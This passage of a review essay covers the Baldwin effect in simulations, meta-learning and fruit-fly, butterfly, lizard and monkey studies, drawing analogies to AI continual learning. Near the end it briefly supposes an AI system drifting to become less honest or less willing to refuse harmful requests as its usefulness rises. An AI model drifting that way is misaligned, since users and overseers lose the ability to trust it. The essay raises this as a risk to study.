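Twenty generations contain 20,000 individuals, far fewer than the million or so that a blind search would need. However, each individual can make up to 1,000 guesses, so the population may try millions of settings. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a guess takes a real organism much less time and energy than producing an offspring. On a computer, testing a guess may take about as much effort as testing a new individual.

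The individuals must also be able to recognise the right network when they find it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Their simulation therefore assumes a fixed standard of success, as the models in the previous section do.

Cooperation can also create such a slope, as Houghton showed by substituting it for learning. The simulated individuals had only 1 and 0 alleles and met in random groups of four. A group succeeded if, at each of the 20 positions, at least one member had the right allele. The average number of right alleles per individual rose quickly to 16 and then more slowly towards 20. At 16, a random group succeeds 97% of the time, so the last few genes again make little difference.

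### How often the innate solution takes over

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that the original simulation supports only one of the two conclusions people drew from it. It showed that selection favours learning, because the wrong alleles vanished while the ? alleles persisted. To show that a learned behaviour becomes innate, a simulation has to continue until the ? alleles are gone too.

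They therefore repeated the simulation between 100,000 and 100 million times for each setting, continuing each run until the innate solution had either taken over the whole population or become impossible. With Hinton and Nowlan's settings, it took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Extrapolating from easier starting conditions, they estimate that without learning it would take over in about 1 run in 10 million.

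Learning improved the odds more than a millionfold, but the innate solution failed to take over in five runs out of six. In one run, every individual had the ? allele at one position by generation 91, so a fully innate network was no longer possible.

The result depends heavily on how easy learning is. If individuals get very few guesses, hardly any succeed and learning cannot guide selection. If they get very many, those with several switches do almost as well as those with none. For a network of 20 connections, the innate solution took over most often when individuals had about 250 guesses, a quarter of the number Hinton and Nowlan allowed.

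When Fontanari and Santos let the limit on guesses vary between individuals and pass to their offspring, selection favoured high limits rather than that number. This is because the fitness rule gives an individual that succeeds on its fiftieth guess a higher score if its limit is 2,000 than if it is 250. A higher limit can therefore help an individual while making its species less likely to acquire the instinct.

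The starting mix of alleles also matters. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that ordinary selection could solve the problem without learning when half the starting alleles were right and half were wrong, which made a complete set much easier to assemble by chance. Fontanari and Santos later found that when ? alleles are rare at the start, learning lowers the odds that the innate solution takes over, probably because individuals with a few switches compete with the fully innate ones.

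These numbers come from a problem designed to be nearly impossible without learning. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the effect is of little interest if evolution can usually reach a useful trait through successive small improvements. Fontanari and Santos think most complex organs evolved that way, and they treat how much the effect matters in nature as an empirical question.

When the innate solution takes over, the population has no ? alleles left, so no individual could learn a different network if that one became useful instead. Selection in a stable world can therefore make an instinct brittle by removing the flexibility that produced it.

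### Learning can also slow evolution

Baldwin wrote that learning prevents the "incidence of natural selection", a phrase he borrowed from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Animals that learn a necessary skill survive even if their instincts are poor. This gives the species time to evolve a better instinct, but it also reduces the pressure to do so.

For example, suppose an animal's fitness follows a bell curve, exp(−*x*²/2), where *x* is its distance from the ideal behaviour. One animal is born at a distance of 2 and another at a distance of 3. Without learning, the first is about 12 times as fit as the second. If learning halves each animal's distance, they end up at 1 and 1.5, and the first is less than twice as fit. Both animals are better off, but selection between them is much weaker.

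In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, two incomplete networks were equally fit until learning created a difference. The effect of learning on evolution therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitness curve. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes an earlier model in which plasticity slowed evolution if fitness followed a bell curve, but sped it up if fitness followed exp(−*x*⁴), which drops more sharply.

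The amount of learning also affects how fast evolution proceeds. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1991 experiment in which Ron Keesing and David Stork evolved the starting weights of networks that learned to recognise digits. Evolution was slow with too little learning, because useful starting weights were hard to tell from useless ones, and with too much, because a network could do well from almost any starting weights. It went faster when the amount of learning varied at random, because some networks then had little time to make up for a poor start.

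Learning can also help a population leave a good solution for a better one. Mills and Watson, in *On Crossing Fitness Valleys with the Baldwin Effect*, simulated genomes of 20 genes with two useful combinations, which had fitnesses of 10 and 100. The two combinations differed in five genes, and every combination between them had a fitness of 1. A population of 200 started at the poorer combination. Each individual tried 1,024 random variations on its inherited combination during its lifetime and kept using the best it had found.

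The learners' genes moved to the better combination in an average of 13.3 generations, while a population without learning needed at least 2,382. In biology, this would save a great deal of evolutionary time. But the learners went through about 2.7 million trials and the population without learning went through fewer than half a million, so learning took more computation when simulated.

The individuals in this simulation never lost their plasticity. Their genes moved to the better combination, and the individuals kept trying variations around it. Mills and Watson conclude that a behaviour can become innate without any loss of the ability to learn. They also argue that if a population lost that ability at the first useful combination, learning could no longer help it reach a better one nearby.

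Learning can change which instincts evolve, as well as how fast they evolve. In *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017), simulated animals search for food in an environment that changes in cycles. Those that cannot learn evolve to specialise in one kind of food, while those that can learn evolve into generalists. This difference depends on how fast the animals learn compared with how often the environment changes. A species that learns may therefore inherit tendencies that would be bad for a species that cannot.

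### Networks with fixed and learning parts

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning is blind guessing and the right answer never changes. Kozielska and Weissing made both more realistic in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024). They evolved populations of 1,000 individuals, each with a ten-node network that predicts how nourishing a food item is from a cue such as its colour. The genes set 33 numbers in the network. Learning can change four of them, the weights leading into the output, and the other 29 stay fixed for life.

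An individual spends the first part of its life learning. At each step it meets a random item, predicts its quality and then finds out the true quality. Each of the four weights changes by

Δ*w* = *L*(*Q* − *Q*ₚ)*x*,

where *Q* is the true quality, *Q*ₚ the prediction, *x* the activity of the node that feeds the weight, and *L* an inherited learning rate. This is close to the rule for the pecking bird, except that here the error adjusts a network instead of a single estimate.

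After the learning period, the weights stay fixed and the individual forages. At each step it chooses whichever of five items its network rates highest. The more food it gets, the more offspring it has. Its offspring inherit the length of its learning period and, apart from occasional mutations, the network it was born with. A longer learning period leaves less time for foraging, which is the only disadvantage of learning in the model.

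The possible cues lay on a circle. One point on it marked the best food, and quality fell on either side. That point stayed still during a lifetime but moved every one, ten or 100 generations, by a short, medium or long distance. Most simulations ran for 50,000 generations.

When the researchers prevented learning, evolution still coped well with small, rare changes in which food was best. If the best food shifted slightly every 100 generations, networks that could not learn chose food almost as well as those that could, and they gathered more of it because they spent no time learning. If the best food changed greatly every generation, the networks that could not learn did no better than chance.

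When the length of the learning period could evolve, learning mostly disappeared in the most stable conditions and survived where changes were frequent or large. With a life of 500 steps and a change every generation, individuals evolved to spend about 17 steps learning. Under some intermediate conditions, learning survived in some runs and vanished in others. Lange and Sprekeler's networks showed a similar split near the boundary where learning and not learning worked equally well.

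These results show more about how learning persists than about how it first evolves. A random network gains little from a few learning steps, so selection could reduce the learning period to zero in the early generations. To prevent this, Kozielska and Weissing fixed the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations, while the networks evolved. However, some populations later lost learning and then regained it.

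A shorter life made learning less likely to survive, especially when changes were small or rare. Each lesson takes up 2% of a 50-step life. Where learning did survive, individuals with 50 steps took fewer lessons than those with 500, but they spent a larger share of their lives on lessons and chose food less well afterwards. This agrees with the bandit model, in which a learner needs enough time to recover what it loses by exploring.

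Other results were less expected. The frequency and size of the changes affected whether learning survived, but made almost no difference to how long the successful learners spent on it. Once a population was good at learning, its inborn predictions hardly followed the changes, and each generation relied on what it learned instead. Learning was also less likely to survive when only a narrow range of food was nourishing, even though mistakes then did more harm, because most of the items an individual sampled were worthless and gave it little information about where the good food was.

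Learning could transform a network's predictions by changing only four of its weights. The other 29 values stayed fixed, but this did not keep the network's behaviour stable. This is a reason to be cautious about proposals to protect an AI system's values by freezing part of its network, since the frozen part's effect depends on the rest of the network. A ten-node network cannot show how serious this problem would be in a large model.

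Conditions in the simulation also never change within a lifetime, so it leaves out the difficulty that matters most for continual learning. Kozielska and Weissing say their approach could handle such changes, but leave this for later work.

### What AI developers can inherit directly

AI researchers have borrowed the Baldwin effect mainly for meta-learning, which means training a system so that it can learn new tasks quickly. A well-known method from 2017, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any of a family of tasks in a few steps. If *θ* stands for the starting weights, one step of learning on a task gives

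*θ*′ = *θ* − α∇*L*(*θ*),

where *L* is the network's error on the task, ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest, and α is the learning rate. MAML then measures the error at *θ*′ and adjusts *θ* to reduce it, averaged over many tasks. In other words, it judges starting weights by what they become after learning.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) groups MAML with Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, because both discard what an individual learns and keep only an improved starting point. But MAML calculates how each starting weight affected the final result, while natural selection can only favour the individuals that did well.

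Fernando and colleagues replaced that calculation with simulated evolution. In one task, each network had to learn a different wave from ten points on its curve. The evolved networks learned about as well as those trained with MAML, and their predictions were already wave-shaped before any learning. No single innate wave could have fitted every lifetime, so the general shape became innate through evolution, while the details were still learned.

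In a more recent experiment, evolution improved learning without producing any measurable innate skill. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) let networks learn a task, selected the ones that did best afterwards, and gave their offspring slightly altered copies of the parents' weights from before learning. After 2,000 generations of learning to balance a pole, the networks were no better at birth than untrained ones.

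The evolved networks learned faster. On another task, matching items such as plants and animals to their attributes, an unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach a set standard, while a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. This comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve the network, but it shows that selection for learning can produce better learners instead of instincts.

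Developers can avoid this indirect route by saving the weights a model has after learning and using them as the starting point for the next model. Midler and Pan Vazquez call this direct transfer "Lamarckian" because the next model inherits acquired traits. Some earlier studies of evolving networks transferred weights in this way, so they do not strictly demonstrate the Baldwin effect. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) describes networks in which evolution changes one group of layers and lifetime learning changes another, and warns that this split does not by itself demonstrate the effect either.

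A body cannot copy what it learns into its genes because it would have to work out which genetic changes would make its offspring develop the learned behaviour. Hinton and Nowlan describe this as a severe computational problem. Turney makes the same point about computers, where copying is trivial if a program inherits the same thing it learns, such as a network's weights, but generally very hard if the two differ.

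Both situations occur in AI. A developer can easily make exact copies of a model's updated weights and of the notes in its persistent memory. But moving a lesson from the model's notes or current input into its weights takes further training, because nobody can tell by inspection which weights to change.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, studied how Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, come to store lessons in their weights during training. They compared a model's weights to genes and in-context learning to plasticity. In one experiment, small models learned to give each of 1,623 handwritten characters one of two labels. Each prompt included a labeled example of the character to be classified, so a model could either copy that label or rely on what its weights had stored.

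When the labels kept changing during training and the examples were reliable, the models relied on the prompt. When the labels stayed the same, models that began by copying from the prompt gradually came to rely on their weights. To tell whether a model was using its prompt or its weights, the researchers gave it prompts whose labels conflicted with those in training. Models that relied on their weights tended to ignore the new labels. A frozen model trained on long-stable facts might similarly disregard a correction in its input.

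Ku and colleagues compare this shift to genetic assimilation, but the shift does not always happen. When the examples in the prompt were perfectly reliable, the models kept using them even if the labels never changed. In a second task, predicting points on a wave, the models used their weights first and the prompt later. Ku and colleagues think a model first adopts whichever method is easier to learn. They leave open whether early in-context learning helps a model acquire difficult skills in its weights, which would be closer to what Baldwin proposed.

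Copying learned weights is not always best, even where developers can do it. Fernando and colleagues compared Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance in a simulated running animal. Under Baldwinian inheritance, the animal's weights returned to their inherited values before each new trial and before reproduction. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the animal kept its learned weights throughout and passed them on.

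When the animal had to match a target speed that rose a little from trial to trial, Lamarckian inheritance worked better, because what the animal learned in one trial was a good starting point for the next. When it had to switch between running forwards and backwards between trials, the Lamarckian animals only ran backwards and did worse than animals that could not learn at all. The Baldwinian animals learned to run in whichever direction the trial required. The comparison on this second task used only five evolutionary runs, two of them Lamarckian.

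The experiment was about running, but copied weights would carry changes in values as well as skills. If a model's values drift while it learns in use, a successor built on its updated weights starts with that drift. A developer can remove the drift by going back to the originally released weights, but then also loses anything useful the model has learned since.

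## Experiments and field studies on animals

Studies of living animals are a harder test of these ideas than simulations, because a simulation's programmer decides how learning works and what drawbacks it has. Researchers can compare existing species, but Dunlap and colleagues point out that such comparisons rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. Others set the conditions themselves and watch animals evolve in the laboratory, mostly the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which can produce a new generation every two weeks.

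*Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953) describes an early experiment of this kind, though it involved no learning. Conrad Waddington heated fly pupae to 40°C for four hours, and about 40% of the adults that emerged lacked a small vein that normally crosses the wing. He bred from those flies, heated their offspring and repeated the process. After about 14 generations, a few unheated flies in the selected line also lacked the vein. By breeding from these, he obtained lines in which nearly every fly lacked it.

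A response to the environment can become innate within a few dozen generations, at least when experimenters choose which animals breed. Another 50 years passed before anyone tested whether learning has a similar effect on behaviour.

### Breeding flies that learn

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) reports a 51-generation experiment that Mery ran with Tadeusz Kawecki. The experiment used female flies' choice of where to lay their eggs, which they make many times in their lives. Flies feed on the fruit they lay on, so they can find out whether it is any good.

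In each generation, 150 flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly, one made from orange juice and the other from pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one dish contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then replaced both dishes with quinine-free ones, and did so again three hours later. They raised the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had never been bitter. A fly that remembered which fruit to avoid therefore left more offspring.

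The fruit that was bitter changed with each generation, so an innate preference for either would have helped only half the time. Eight populations lived under these conditions, while eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

In the early generations, the bitter dish had no visible effect on the flies' later choices. From generation 15 on, the selected populations consistently laid more of their eggs on the correct fruit than the controls did. Mery estimates that by generation 23 their learning gave them a 15% fitness advantage over the controls. When neither dish contained quinine, the selected flies chose between the fruits as the controls did, so their innate preference had not changed.

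In further tests, the researchers shut flies in vials with bitter fruit for one or more 45-minute sessions. One session was enough to change the choices of the selected flies, while the controls needed three to five. After seven sessions the two groups behaved almost identically, so the selected flies learned faster but did not end up with a stronger aversion. They also remembered longer. The training still affected their choices after three hours, but had no detectable effect on the controls after two.

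Selection on one narrow task, involving orange and pineapple, improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences. The selected flies also learned better about apple and tomato, which had played no part in their selection. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes a later test in which an odour signalled that the tube holding the flies was about to shake violently. The selected flies learned this better too, and after repeated training they remembered it better a day later, although selection had never required them to remember anything for more than about six hours.

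Other attempts have had mixed results. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that *Nasonia* wasps, which lay their eggs in the pupae of other insects, improved at learning within ten generations when researchers bred from females that had learned to associate a colour with a place to lay. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, selection changed how flies climbed but not how well they learned or remembered. Selecting the animals that do best on a test of learning doesn't guarantee better learners, because traits other than learning may also affect the score.

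### The price of being able to learn

If flies can evolve better learning within a year, it is odd that wild flies have not already done so. Kawecki suspects that the benefits are too small to outweigh the drawbacks.

To test whether selection for learning had drawbacks, Mery and Kawecki measured how well larvae from the selected and control populations competed for food. Because the two kinds look alike, the researchers put each against larvae of a third strain, whose adults have white eyes, with so little food that fewer than half survived. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, compared with about 55% for flies from the populations bred for learning.

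Crosses between the selected populations performed just as poorly, which rules out inbreeding as the explanation. The larvae had also had no chance to use the skill for which the researchers had selected their parents, so having the ability harmed the flies whether or not they used it. In the inequality from the mathematical models, *r* − *c* > *f*, this part of *c* applies even to an individual that never learns anything.

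Females selected for better learning lived 15% less long than the controls, and males 10% less. Conversely, *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies that had evolved longer lives were almost 40% worse at learning when young. Flies bred to develop on very poor food also became worse learners.

These drawbacks are fairly specific. Kawecki reports no difference between the selected and control populations in body size, speed of development or early egg-laying when conditions were good, and no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites that attack the larvae. Early death may hardly matter outside the laboratory, because few wild flies grow old. Competition between larvae probably matters a great deal, since flies lay many eggs on small pieces of fruit that soon rot.

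Learning may not have a comparable drawback in AI systems. A fly must divide a limited supply of energy between its brain and the rest of its body, whereas a developer can buy more computing power. However, the experiments show that a test that measures only the benefits of learning can miss a serious drawback, since the populations looked equally healthy under good conditions.

### Learning when the right choice never changes

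In the first experiment, the right fruit changed every generation, and theorists expect learning to be an advantage in such conditions. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, kept the right fruit the same to find out whether learning would still evolve, and whether a chance to learn would speed up or slow down the evolution of an instinct.

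They used four sets of conditions, with eight populations in each.

| Conditions | Bitter fruit in the first three hours | Fruit from which the researchers kept eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Innate Orange | None | Orange |
| Learning Orange | Pineapple | Orange |
| Innate Pineapple | None | Pineapple |
| Learning Pineapple | Orange | Pineapple |

In the two "Innate" groups, flies could not find out which fruit was better, so only an inborn preference could help them. Flies in the "Learning" groups could also go by the taste of quinine. Eight control populations never encountered quinine, and the researchers kept their eggs from one fruit in one generation and from the other fruit in the next.

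The experiment ran for 47 generations. One population died in an accident at the start. At generation 27, insecticide poisoning in the laboratory wiped out 14 of the remaining 39 and shrank several others, one of them to about 20 adults. The researchers suspended selection for five generations to let the survivors recover. Tests on related populations ten generations later found no sign of harm from inbreeding, but only four populations remained in each of the pineapple groups, so the later results come from a small sample.

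Learning did evolve. By generation 46, both Learning groups responded to quinine more strongly than the matching Innate groups, which showed no detectable response. The right answer had been the same for every generation, so Mery and Kawecki concluded that learning can evolve in an unchanging environment.

Stable conditions favour a fixed response only if the animals have already evolved a good instinct, because *f* in the inequality is the chance that the animal's actual inherited response is right. These flies had not evolved one. They began by laying 58% of their eggs on orange and 42% on pineapple, so their innate preference would have had to change a great deal to become an instinct for pineapple. A model by the biologist Daniel Papaj had predicted that learning would help under such conditions until the innate preference approached its best value. After nearly 50 generations the flies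 were still far from that value, and their progress had slowed. Learning may therefore remain useful permanently when evolution cannot easily improve a poor instinct.

The opportunity to learn helped an innate preference evolve in flies selected for pineapple but hindered it in flies selected for orange. To measure innate preference, the researchers gave flies clean dishes throughout. At generation 46, the four Learning Pineapple populations laid between 45% and 52% of their eggs on pineapple. The Innate Pineapple populations laid between 41% and 43% there, about the same as their ancestors. Among flies selected for orange, the Innate Orange populations evolved a stronger innate preference than the populations that could learn.

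The evidence is stronger for orange than for pineapple. If learning made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the orange groups would occur by chance about 4% of the time at generation 23 and 2% at generation 46. For pineapple, the figures were 2% and 20%. The 20% falls to about 3% if the analysis also includes the eggs from the middle three hours.

Kawecki later proposed a reason for the difference. Flies that strongly prefer the wrong fruit rarely sample the right one, so they learn little, while those that already strongly prefer the right fruit have little left to learn. Experience should therefore most affect flies with no strong preference.

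Some invented numbers show how this could help one instinct and hinder another. Suppose two flies have innate preferences of 20% and 40% for pineapple, and learning raises these to 24% and 55%. The second fly goes from laying twice as many eggs on pineapple as the first to laying 2.3 times as many, so selection between them is stronger. If two other flies have innate preferences of 60% and 80% for orange, and learning raises these to 75% and 84%, the second fly's advantage falls from a third to about an eighth, so selection is weaker. The real flies' preferences started below 50% for pineapple and above 50% for orange, which is consistent with this example. Such an effect would reconcile Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, in which learning sped up evolution, with the models in which learning slowed it down.

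Every generation of the Learning Pineapple flies had met bitter orange, yet by the last three hours, when the researchers collected eggs for the next generation, a lesson about bitter orange had no detectable effect on them. They responded much better to bitter pineapple, which none of their ancestors had met in the experiment. If the flies did not use the lesson about orange, it is hard to see how it could have affected their evolution. Mery and Kawecki suggest three possible explanations, which they did not test. A few flies may have learned the lesson, but too few to detect, or earlier generations may have learned it better. Flies may also like to lay where others have laid, in which case a general shift towards pineapple would have helped a preference for pineapple to spread.

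### Which lessons animals are ready to learn

The two experiments with quinine differed in how often the right fruit changed, but in both the bitter taste was a perfectly reliable guide. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) separately varied how constant the best action was and how reliably a fruit fly's own experience indicated the best action, over 30 generations. In this experiment, which also appears in Dunlap-Lehtilä's thesis, the two factors together determined whether learning evolved.

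In a second experiment, which lasted 40 generations, Dunlap and Stephens investigated why animals learn some things more easily than others, as Garcia and Koelling's rats did with taste and illness. Nobody can check what the rats' ancestors experienced, but Dunlap and Stephens could control what their flies experienced over generations. They paired quinine with colours and odours and varied how reliable each kind of cue was, so that odour was the better guide for some populations and colour for others.

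The flies evolved to learn best from whichever cue had been reliable for their ancestors. *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), a press release from the University of Minnesota, describes this as confirming that reliability over many generations determines what animals can learn. That claim is rather strong for an experiment on two kinds of cue in one species. The experiment shows that a difference in reliability alone can produce a bias like the rats'. Follow-up work on these flies will have to rely on existing data because the evolved populations died out during the pandemic shutdown, according to *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page on Cognition on the Wing, the website of Dunlap's laboratory.

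Biases of this kind also affect what animals learn from each other. *Animal learning as a source of developmental bias* (Laland, Toyokawa and Oudman, 2020) describes young laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that became afraid of snakes after watching other monkeys react to snakes with fear. Videos edited to show the same reaction to flowers or a toy rabbit had no such effect. The bias is not absolute, since in an earlier study rhesus monkeys learned to fear kitchen utensils.

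Blackbirds seem to have less protection against learning useless fears. They learn to recognise predators by watching other blackbirds mob them, and experimenters used this to teach blackbirds to fear plastic bottles. A bird that will learn to fear anything can cope with a predator its species has never met, but it can also learn fears that don't help it.

Laland and colleagues argue that learning usually moves behaviour towards what is best for the animal. But they add that animals often learn by simple rules that work well under the natural conditions in which the species evolved, and much less well elsewhere. These rules are themselves inherited, so they can go out of date like any other instinct.

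Predictability matters for other kinds of plasticity too. Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, kept flies for 11 generations at a steady 27°C, in a daily cycle between 21°C and 33°C, or at the same range of temperatures in an order that they reshuffled every week. They then raised descendants of all three groups under identical conditions, so that any remaining differences were genetic. Flies from the regular cycle had evolved better survival. Flies from the shuffled one laid fewer eggs and had not become better at coping with a range of temperatures, so variation alone had not favoured flexibility.

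### From the cage to the wild

Laboratory flies often do little more than choose between two dishes, so they might rely on learning more than wild flies would. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013) gave flies apple and orange food, one palatable and the other not, and then released them in a large greenhouse with traps that gave off the two odours. Flies that had eaten palatable apple food and unpalatable orange food were more likely to go to the apple traps than flies with the opposite experience, so they used what they had learned even when they could fly freely around the greenhouse.

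Learning does not always explain why a species does well in new surroundings. *Drosophila subobscura*, a fly native to Europe, has spread to Chile. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* describes a test in which groups of females chose between banana and strawberry dishes, one of which had earlier contained quinine. The introduced flies learned about as well as the native ones and did better at the task overall only because they laid more eggs.

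### Two innate responses that misfire

Sea turtle hatchlings remain vulnerable to artificial light after they reach the water. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* (2016) reports on 40 green turtle hatchlings tracked with acoustic tags and underwater receivers. Half swam out under natural light and half with an artificial light nearby. With the light on, 88% of the tracks headed towards it, and the hatchlings took an average of 19.5 minutes to leave the area, compared with 15.8 minutes under natural light. The delay exposes them to predators for longer, although the study did not measure how many died.

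A hatchling makes this journey only once, so more flexibility would not obviously help. The practical remedy is to switch off the lights.

In the second case, evolution had recently updated an instinct. Edith's checkerspot butterflies in a Nevada meadow used to lay their eggs on a small native plant, *Collinsia parviflora*. Cattle ranching brought in a European weed, ribwort plantain, and more of the caterpillars survived on it. Females differ genetically in which plant they prefer, and in the 1980s the research group of biologists Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan watched the preference for plantain spread. They warned that the butterflies were coming to depend on a plant whose supply people controlled.

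Singer and Parmesan reported in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (2018) that the butterflies then gave up the native plant entirely. After the ranchers removed their cattle in 2005, grass grew up around the plantain, and the caterpillars, which need warmth, became too cold. The population died out, and observers found no butterflies there from 2008 to 2012. The native plant grew in drier spots that the grass did not affect, so the population could have survived if some females had still used it. In 2013 and 2014 butterflies from elsewhere recolonised the meadow and laid eggs only on the native plant.

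Until 2005, selection consistently favoured females whose preference better suited the conditions at the time, and it eliminated the alternative preference. Conditions then changed within a few years, too fast for that preference to evolve back. A developer who repeatedly retrains a frozen model on recent data could run a similar risk if each new version fits present conditions more closely but loses abilities that seem useless.

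### Predators that learned to leave toads alone

Cane toads have killed many Australian predators, reducing some populations of freshwater crocodiles by more than 70%. The predators are innately ready to eat frog-like animals, so conservationists have tried to ensure that the first toad a predator eats doesn't kill it.

*Ecological immunization* (Georgia Ward-Fear and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial on yellow-spotted monitors, large lizards that eat almost anything they can catch. Just before large poisonous toads reached a floodplain in north-western Australia, the researchers trained wild lizards by offering them small live toads, which carry enough poison to make a lizard ill but not enough to kill it. After the large toads arrived, nine of the 16 trained lizards survived for more than 110 days, compared with only one of 31 untrained lizards. One trained lizard lived alongside the toads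 for at least 482 days.

The later work with crocodiles was larger. Ward-Fear and another group of colleagues put out 2,395 toad baits across four gorge systems. When the toads arrived, many crocodiles, especially small ones, died at a site without baits, but not at nearby baited sites. Where crocodiles could easily move in from other waters, baiting continued to help over several years. With so few sites, something other than the training could explain part of the difference. The lizard trial was small, but it is stronger evidence because it compared individuals in the same place.

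These rescues worked, but they depended on the animals' innate readiness to learn from nausea and on people who arranged a safe first lesson in time. The animals also had to apply what they learned from a small toad or a doctored carcass to a large live toad. An AI system that learns during use could need similar help with any error that does serious damage the first time.

### Lessons that outlast their reasons

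Learned behaviour can also persist after the conditions that produced it have changed. Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten tested this in wild vervet monkeys in their 2013 study, *Potent social learning and conformity shape a wild primate's foraging decisions*. They gave groups of monkeys two trays of maize, one dyed pink and the other blue, and made one colour taste bitter. The monkeys soon ate only the other colour. Several months later, the researchers offered both colours again, but neither tasted bitter.

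The groups mostly kept to their usual colour of maize even though the other colour no longer tasted bitter. By then they included 27 infants that had never tasted bitter maize. All 27 ate the same colour as their mothers, which for 26 of them was the group's usual colour. Males that moved in from a group with the opposite habit switched to the local colour, although their own experience had taught them to avoid it.

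These monkeys lost little by ignoring half the maize, since the other half was just as good. Guppies in another experiment learned a habit that did put them at a disadvantage. In *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy* (1998), Kevin Laland and Kerry Williams trained some fish to take a long route to food when a shorter one was available, then gradually replaced them with untrained fish. Three days after the last trained fish had left, the group still favoured the long route. Fish that had learned it from companions were also slower to learn the short route than fish that had swum alone.

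In both cases the animals could have learned something better but didn't, because they seldom tried the alternative. The bandit learner in the mathematical models has the same weakness once it stops exploring. Copying makes this worse, since a newcomer that follows its elders never gathers the evidence that would show they are wrong. Continual learning in AI could produce such habits if many copies of a model share a memory and act on the notes in it without checking them.

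### Fitness and values

Learning therefore corrects mismatch in animals only under fairly demanding conditions. The animal has to survive its early mistakes, receive a signal that something is wrong, and tend to draw the right lesson from it. It also has to keep sampling after it finds an answer that works. The monitors met the first three conditions with help, but the vervets did not keep sampling. Turtle hatchlings rarely survive their early mistakes. A frozen response is often brittle, but the ability to learn does not guarantee a better one, and the flies bred for that ability were worse off even when they never used it.

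The animal evidence is much less informative about value drift, because biologists judge an outcome by fitness, not by what an animal comes to want. The checkerspots changed what they pursued, and this counted as a success as long as their caterpillars did well. A developer would want to know whether anyone had intended the change. An AI system's equivalent of fitness can likewise rise, as the system becomes better at its job or more popular with users, while it becomes less honest or less willing to refuse harmful requests.

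The fly experiments also did not change the animals' basic likes and dislikes. In Mery's populations, the flies laid fewer than 2% of their eggs on bitter fruit in the first generation, and this aversion stayed the same throughout the experiment. The populations changed in how quickly flies connected the bitterness with a particular fruit. The flies could learn to avoid orange, pineapple, apple or tomato, but nothing in their experience taught them to like quinine. Enquist and colleagues' model also separates fixed values from learned behaviour, but ordinary neural networks do not. Success at teaching crocodiles to avoid toads therefore gives no reason to think that an AI system's values would stay fixed as it learned.

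## Whether training a network resembles evolution or learning

An animal's behaviour reflects both its species' evolution and its own experience, and training a language model resembles each in some ways. If training is like evolution, a frozen model's weights are its instincts, and it learns in context. If training is like an individual's learning, a frozen model is more like an adult who can no longer learn. These comparisons lead to different expectations about when a frozen model will fail and what will happen if its weights start changing again.

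### Training as evolution

The argument that training resembles evolution starts from how little it resembles human learning. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that a language model trains on vastly more text than a person with similar command of language ever sees. People can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples, and they don't suddenly lose it when they learn another. They also don't have separate phases for training and use.

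Buckman therefore compares training with evolution, and in-context learning with human learning. Both training and evolution condense an enormous amount of experience into a compact form, and both can lose old abilities, as when the checkerspot butterflies lost their preference for the native plant. In-context learning, like human learning, is fast and needs few examples.

Training also resembles evolution mathematically. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Under certain assumptions, natural selection on average changes traits in the direction that raises fitness fastest, though far less efficiently. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in an essay on language models and the study of grammar, also call training "hyper-accelerated, data-driven evolution".

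The experiments by Ku and colleagues give this comparison some support, since stable tasks generally pushed small models towards relying on their weights. But when prompts were perfectly reliable, the models kept using them, which fits the comparison less well. Biologists would expect natural selection to remove unnecessary plasticity because plasticity has disadvantages. Ku and colleagues suggest that a network may need almost no resources to maintain in-context learning, or that storing the answers in the weights may be too hard. If the first explanation is right, long training in a stable world need not leave a model with only fixed responses.

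Buckman concedes that the largest language models have more parameters than human DNA has information, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn. Training may therefore store much more in a model's weights than evolution stores in genes.

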